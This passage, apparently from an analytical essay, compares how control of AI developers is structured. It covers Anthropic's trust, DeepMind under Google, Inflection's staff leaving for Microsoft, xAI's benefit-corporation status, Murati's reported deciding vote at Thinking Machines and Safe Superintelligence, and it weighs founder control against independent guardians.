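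The trustees' backgrounds add to the concern. In thezvi's view, the Trust still looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. If so, the founders may understand the dangers of their models better than the trustees do. That supports giving the founders some protection from a mistaken board, but it is weaker support for letting them win every serious disagreement. Appointing trustees with more technical knowledge, or giving trustees the right to hire their own experts, would address the same problem without giving the executives more power.

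The Trust's position should improve when the founders leave. Once the Class F share ends, nobody will hold a fixed majority of the general votes, and the trustees will still elect most of the board. But at least three founders could stay for decades, and Anthropic expects AI to transform the world well before then. On the company's forecasts, the Trust would gain full independence only after Anthropic had made the decisions for which the Trust was most needed.

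## AI developers without an independent mission controller

Most AI developers have no independent body like Anthropic's trustees. Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, xAI, Thinking Machines Lab and Safe Superintelligence have all had a public mission of some kind, but none has had a nonprofit or trust that could outvote the owners. Their leaders were aware of the issue. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for an independent legal structure. Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, who lead Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence, had supplied the OpenAI board with most of its evidence against Altman in 2023 and then signed the letter that helped bring him back.

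### DeepMind's attempt to become independent of Google

When Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014, it promised to set up an ethics board. Neither company would say who sat on it, so outsiders could not tell whether the board had ever objected to anything.

Singh (2021), in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?*, summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the proposals of DeepMind's founders included a partial spin-out and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging* quotes The Verge's account of their reasoning, that such powerful technology "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". Google replied that the proposals made no sense given how much money it had put into DeepMind, and it called off the talks in April 2021. A board consisting mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work instead.

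Google's reply was reasonable from an owner's point of view, since the founders were asking it to keep paying for a company it would no longer control. OpenAI's investors accepted similar terms in 2019, but they knew the terms in advance and could decline to invest. DeepMind's founders had already sold, so they needed the consent of Google, the one party that stood to lose. Before the sale, they would have had more bargaining power or could have stayed independent. *Book review*, a LessWrong post about a history of DeepMind, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which existed in early 2014, show in hindsight that an independent AI company could raise enough money, though with difficulty.

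Google can dismiss DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and it decides which of DeepMind's models to release. Executives on a review board could object to a release, but they would be opposing their own employer. When Hassabis and Google disagreed about control, Google won and he stayed. In April 2023, as part of its response to ChatGPT, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined group. He may well have more influence over AI safety in that job than he would have had at a small independent laboratory. But he keeps the job only as long as Google wants him to, and the merger left no separate laboratory to spin out.

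### Inflection AI and the staff who moved to Microsoft

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, announced his departure in 2019 and moved to a policy job at Google. In 2022 he started Inflection AI with Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman. They made it a PBC, according to the encyclopedia entry *Inflection AI*, and in June 2023 it raised $1.3 billion at a valuation of $4 billion. Nine months later, Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 employees. Robison (2024), in *Why Microsoft’s surprise deal with $4 billion startup Inflection*, called this the most important "non-acquisition" in AI. Microsoft had made a similar offer to OpenAI's staff four months earlier, but they never had to take it up.

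Microsoft agreed to pay Inflection $650 million. About $620 million was for a licence to use Inflection's models, and about $30 million was for Inflection to waive any legal claims over the hiring, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft to pay Inflection AI US$650 million after hiring most of staff*. The licence was not exclusive, so Inflection could still use its models. It also kept its directors and its status as a PBC, but it had lost most of the people who knew how to improve the models. Bloomberg's *Inflection AI Plans Pivot After Most Employees Go to Microsoft* (2024) reported that Inflection turned to selling to businesses.

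PBC law binds a company's directors, but it doesn't require employees to stay and pursue the public benefit. Inflection's directors could have dismissed Suleyman, held back a model, or refused Microsoft the licence. But refusing the licence would not have kept the staff, and investors would have lost the fee. No public dispute arose between Inflection's leaders that a board might have settled, because the chief executive and chief scientist left together.

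Investors did fairly well. Hu and Varghese reported in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that Inflection was using the fee to pay some investors, including the firms Greylock and Dragoneer, 1.5 times what they had put in. The fee was too small to pay everyone at that rate, because Inflection had raised more than $1.5 billion. Hoffman had interests on several sides. He was a co-founder of Inflection, a partner at Greylock and, as Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff* noted, a member of Microsoft's board. A source told Fast Company Middle East that Microsoft also based Suleyman's pay partly on his equity in Inflection. None of this shows that anyone acted improperly, but no one in the negotiations had the sole job of asking what would happen to the public benefit.

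A trust that elected Inflection's directors could have put such a person on the board, and those directors could have insisted on better terms or refused the licence. They still could not have stopped the resignations, because mission guardians have power over investors' votes and the staff did not need a vote to leave.

### xAI's short time as a benefit corporation

Elon Musk set up xAI in Nevada in 2023 as a benefit corporation, that state's version of a PBC. Its stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required the company to assess its progress annually and publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*.

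xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC) in May 2024, according to state records reported in MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. At the time, Musk was suing OpenAI in an earlier version of the case that a jury decided in 2026. A year later, one of his lawyers was still describing xAI as a PBC in court filings against OpenAI and seemed not to know about the change, according to a video summary of CNBC's reporting on Dailymotion. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, which found the Nevada filings, accused xAI of adopting the status for publicity. xAI never published an impact report.

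Dropping its benefit corporation status probably made little difference to how xAI behaved, because benefit corporation law gives the public no right to sue and critics say Nevada protects companies even from their own shareholders. But the change shows how little a voluntary mission binds a controlling owner. xAI only had to file some paperwork, and even Musk's lawyer apparently didn't notice. OpenAI, by contrast, spent a year negotiating with two attorneys general before it could restructure, and it had to keep its nonprofit in charge.

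Musk merged xAI with his social network, X, in 2025 and then with his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. He has the dominant vote at SpaceX, so he can replace whoever runs its AI business, and the other stockholders can't realistically replace him. He can also order or stop the release of a model. An executive who disagrees with him can try to persuade him or can leave. SpaceX's other investors have even less influence over AI than xAI's had, because their stock covers rockets, satellites, a social network and AI, and they can't sell their stake in the AI business without selling the rest.

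*Book review* calls it strange that Musk, who often warned about a big corporation controlling AI, has put his own AI company inside a trillion-dollar conglomerate, and raises the possibility that he was only worried about Google. OpenAI's early correspondence supports that suspicion, because in 2017 Musk wanted "initial control" of a for-profit OpenAI. He may have objected less to concentrated power than to who held it.

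### Thinking Machines and Murati's deciding vote

Murati left OpenAI in late 2024 and launched Thinking Machines Lab the following February. In spring 2025 The Information obtained documents that the company had shared with potential investors. The documents gave Murati a board vote equal to the other directors' combined votes plus one.

Murati would have one more vote than the other directors combined, so she would win every board vote she took part in, even if investors later added directors. On a board of five, for example, she would have five votes and the others would have four. This is more direct than the usual kind of founder control. Mark Zuckerberg can elect and remove Meta's directors, but until he removes them, a majority of them can vote against him.

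Garfinkle (2025) reported in *The new extreme in 'founder friendly' deals* that the founding team would also hold shares with 100 times the normal votes. If they owned one of every 100 shares, they would have 100 votes for every 99 held by the other shareholders.

These terms are plausible but unconfirmed. They come from documents written before the deal closed, and Thinking Machines declined to comment to Garfinkle. The documents valued the company at $10 billion, but it raised its $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation, so other terms may have changed too. Cliffipedia's *Thinking Machines Lab* repeats the claim about her deciding vote but isn't independent evidence for it. If the company is a Delaware corporation, its certificate would have to set out any extra votes for a director, and an outsider could get a copy from the state, as Zach Stein-Perlman did with Anthropic's.

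If the reports are right, the directors can't dismiss Murati as chief executive against her will. Palazzolo's *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* reports that Murati can in effect veto board decisions such as selling the company or firing executives. The other founders might be able to vote her off the board, depending on how many shares they hold and what the certificate allows. At OpenAI, by contrast, four directors were able to dismiss Altman and give Murati his job.

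In June 2026, Murati said of her time at OpenAI that decision-making "should not hinge on one person", and that there should be checks and balances. Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup's A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026) reports that she wants to apply this lesson by sharing knowledge and tools with people outside the company. Sharing a model lets outsiders examine it, but it doesn't let them overrule her. Her remark is hard to reconcile with the voting rights that investors were reportedly offered.

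Thinking Machines has shown some caution. When it launched a model called Inkling 2 Small in November 2026, it withheld the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It planned to publish them the following week, after outside experts had finished testing the model's safety, according to ANI's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. A developer can't take back weights that other people have copied. But the delay was voluntary, and under the reported terms Murati could skip the testing next time even if every other director objected.

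Her power to win any board vote has not kept her colleagues from leaving. After she turned down a $1 billion takeover offer from Meta in mid-2025, Meta hired five of the company's founding members. By July 2026, 13 of the 42 original employees had left, including three of the six co-founders, according to Dagens PS's *Hajpade startupen tappar medgrundare*. Lilian Weng, another former OpenAI executive, left that month after long illness and overwork. *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines to rejoin OpenAI amid health struggles* (Ramesh, 2026) reported that she chose OpenAI for its more structured environment. Weng's reasons had nothing to do with who controlled the board, and people often leave startups.

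### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They wrote that building superintelligence safely was the company's "sole focus" (Fortune (2024)). This mission is clear, but SSI has not made its voting terms public, so outsiders can't tell whether its board could dismiss Sutskever or overrule him on a release. According to Gioino, Fried and Reiter note only that neither he nor Murati installed guardians. Sutskever helped write the 2017 email warning that Musk might get "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", but he has not explained what would prevent the head of SSI from having the same control.

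SSI's biggest known test came in 2025, when Meta tried to buy the company and SSI refused. Gross, then chief executive, left on 29 June, reportedly for Meta. Sutskever took over his job and kept direct charge of the technical team, according to Neowin's *Ilya Sutskever officially named Safe Superintelligence CEO, shuts down acquisition rumors*. It is unclear whether Gross had wanted to accept Meta's offer. The change was quicker and more orderly than the one at OpenAI, but it left Sutskever in charge of both management and research.

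In the summer of 2026 SSI still had no product, and so no customers to please, but it had investors and needed computers. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that the company had raised $7 billion by August and might soon unveil its first model. In July the chip maker Nvidia invested in SSI and agreed to give it access to a new computing platform, which should increase its capacity to train models about tenfold. Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed only after getting "rare access" to research that SSI keeps secret from almost everyone. Nvidia could insist on seeing whether SSI's work was promising, but nobody representing the public has a comparable right to check whether it is safe.

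Thinking Machines may come to depend on Nvidia too. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Thinking Machines was in talks to raise $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from Nvidia. Nvidia's share would be larger than the company's entire first round. Murati's reported voting rights would stop Nvidia from outvoting her, but Nvidia could still attach conditions to its money and chips.

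### The case for a controller everyone can identify

The usual argument for putting a founder or parent company clearly in charge is speed. Jesse Fried told Gioino that at Anthropic, managers and investors also need the agreement of the Trust or its directors, which can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. A company that has to persuade three groups before it changes its plans will sometimes miss an opportunity, which could as easily be a safety improvement as a product. But a guardian who delays a dangerous release also slows the company down, so whether the delay is a fault depends on the release.

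A better argument is that a strong founder can protect a mission from investors without a guardian. Investors tend to collect board seats as a startup raises money, until they control the board. Greg Sands, an investor who spoke to Garfinkle, saw Murati's extra votes as a "governance innovation" that prevents this. Murati turned down Meta's $1 billion offer, and SSI also refused an offer from Meta. A board controlled by investors might have accepted either offer, and the company's purpose would have depended on Zuckerberg. A founder with control can therefore do part of a guardian's job as long as they believe in the mission.

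Other investors were divided. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures thought the risk to investors was tolerable because a company like Microsoft would probably pay one or two billion dollars to hire Murati's team if the business failed. The prospect of a deal like Inflection's, which separated a PBC from its people, is thus also a reason for investors to accept founder control. Nnamdi Okike of 645 Ventures objected that if one founder can win every vote, the board can't do its main job of governing major decisions. Justin Stevens of Overlap Holdings replied, in effect, that founders like this are already in charge and the contract only puts that in writing.

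It is easier to tell who is responsible for a decision when a company is openly run by one controller. When Google refused to give DeepMind independence, everybody knew who had decided and why. It is much harder to say who was responsible for the outcome at OpenAI in November 2023, because the directors, Altman, the staff and Microsoft all had a part in it. A regulator or a court will usually find it easier to deal with one controller who can't blame a trust or a committee. Owners also lose money if their company causes a disaster, while guardians with no stake don't. But owners may pay for only a small part of the harm, like the owners of Laster's polluting factory.

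But knowing who is responsible for a decision is much less useful to people who can't do anything about it. Suppose the safety staff at one of these companies believe a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, and the controller wants to release it anyway. The staff can argue, resign or go to the press. If they resign, the company loses the people most worried about the model, and a competitor probably hires them. At OpenAI the safety committee could halt the release, and at Anthropic four directors chosen by the Trust could outvote the other three. These powers have serious weaknesses, but they at least give someone who disagrees with the chief executive a vote.

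Fried and Reiter predict that few companies will choose to adopt guardians whom investors can't remove, and they warn regulators not to count on firms to do so. Murati's and Sutskever's choices fit the prediction, although both founded their companies before the paper appeared. Founders who have seen a board dismiss a chief executive are unlikely to give their own boards that power, and a parent company like Google has even less reason to give up control. If most AI developers operate without such guardians, the public will need checks that don't depend on a company's own charter. For example, a law requiring outside safety tests before release would apply to Musk, Google and Murati, and Murati couldn't use her extra votes to override it.
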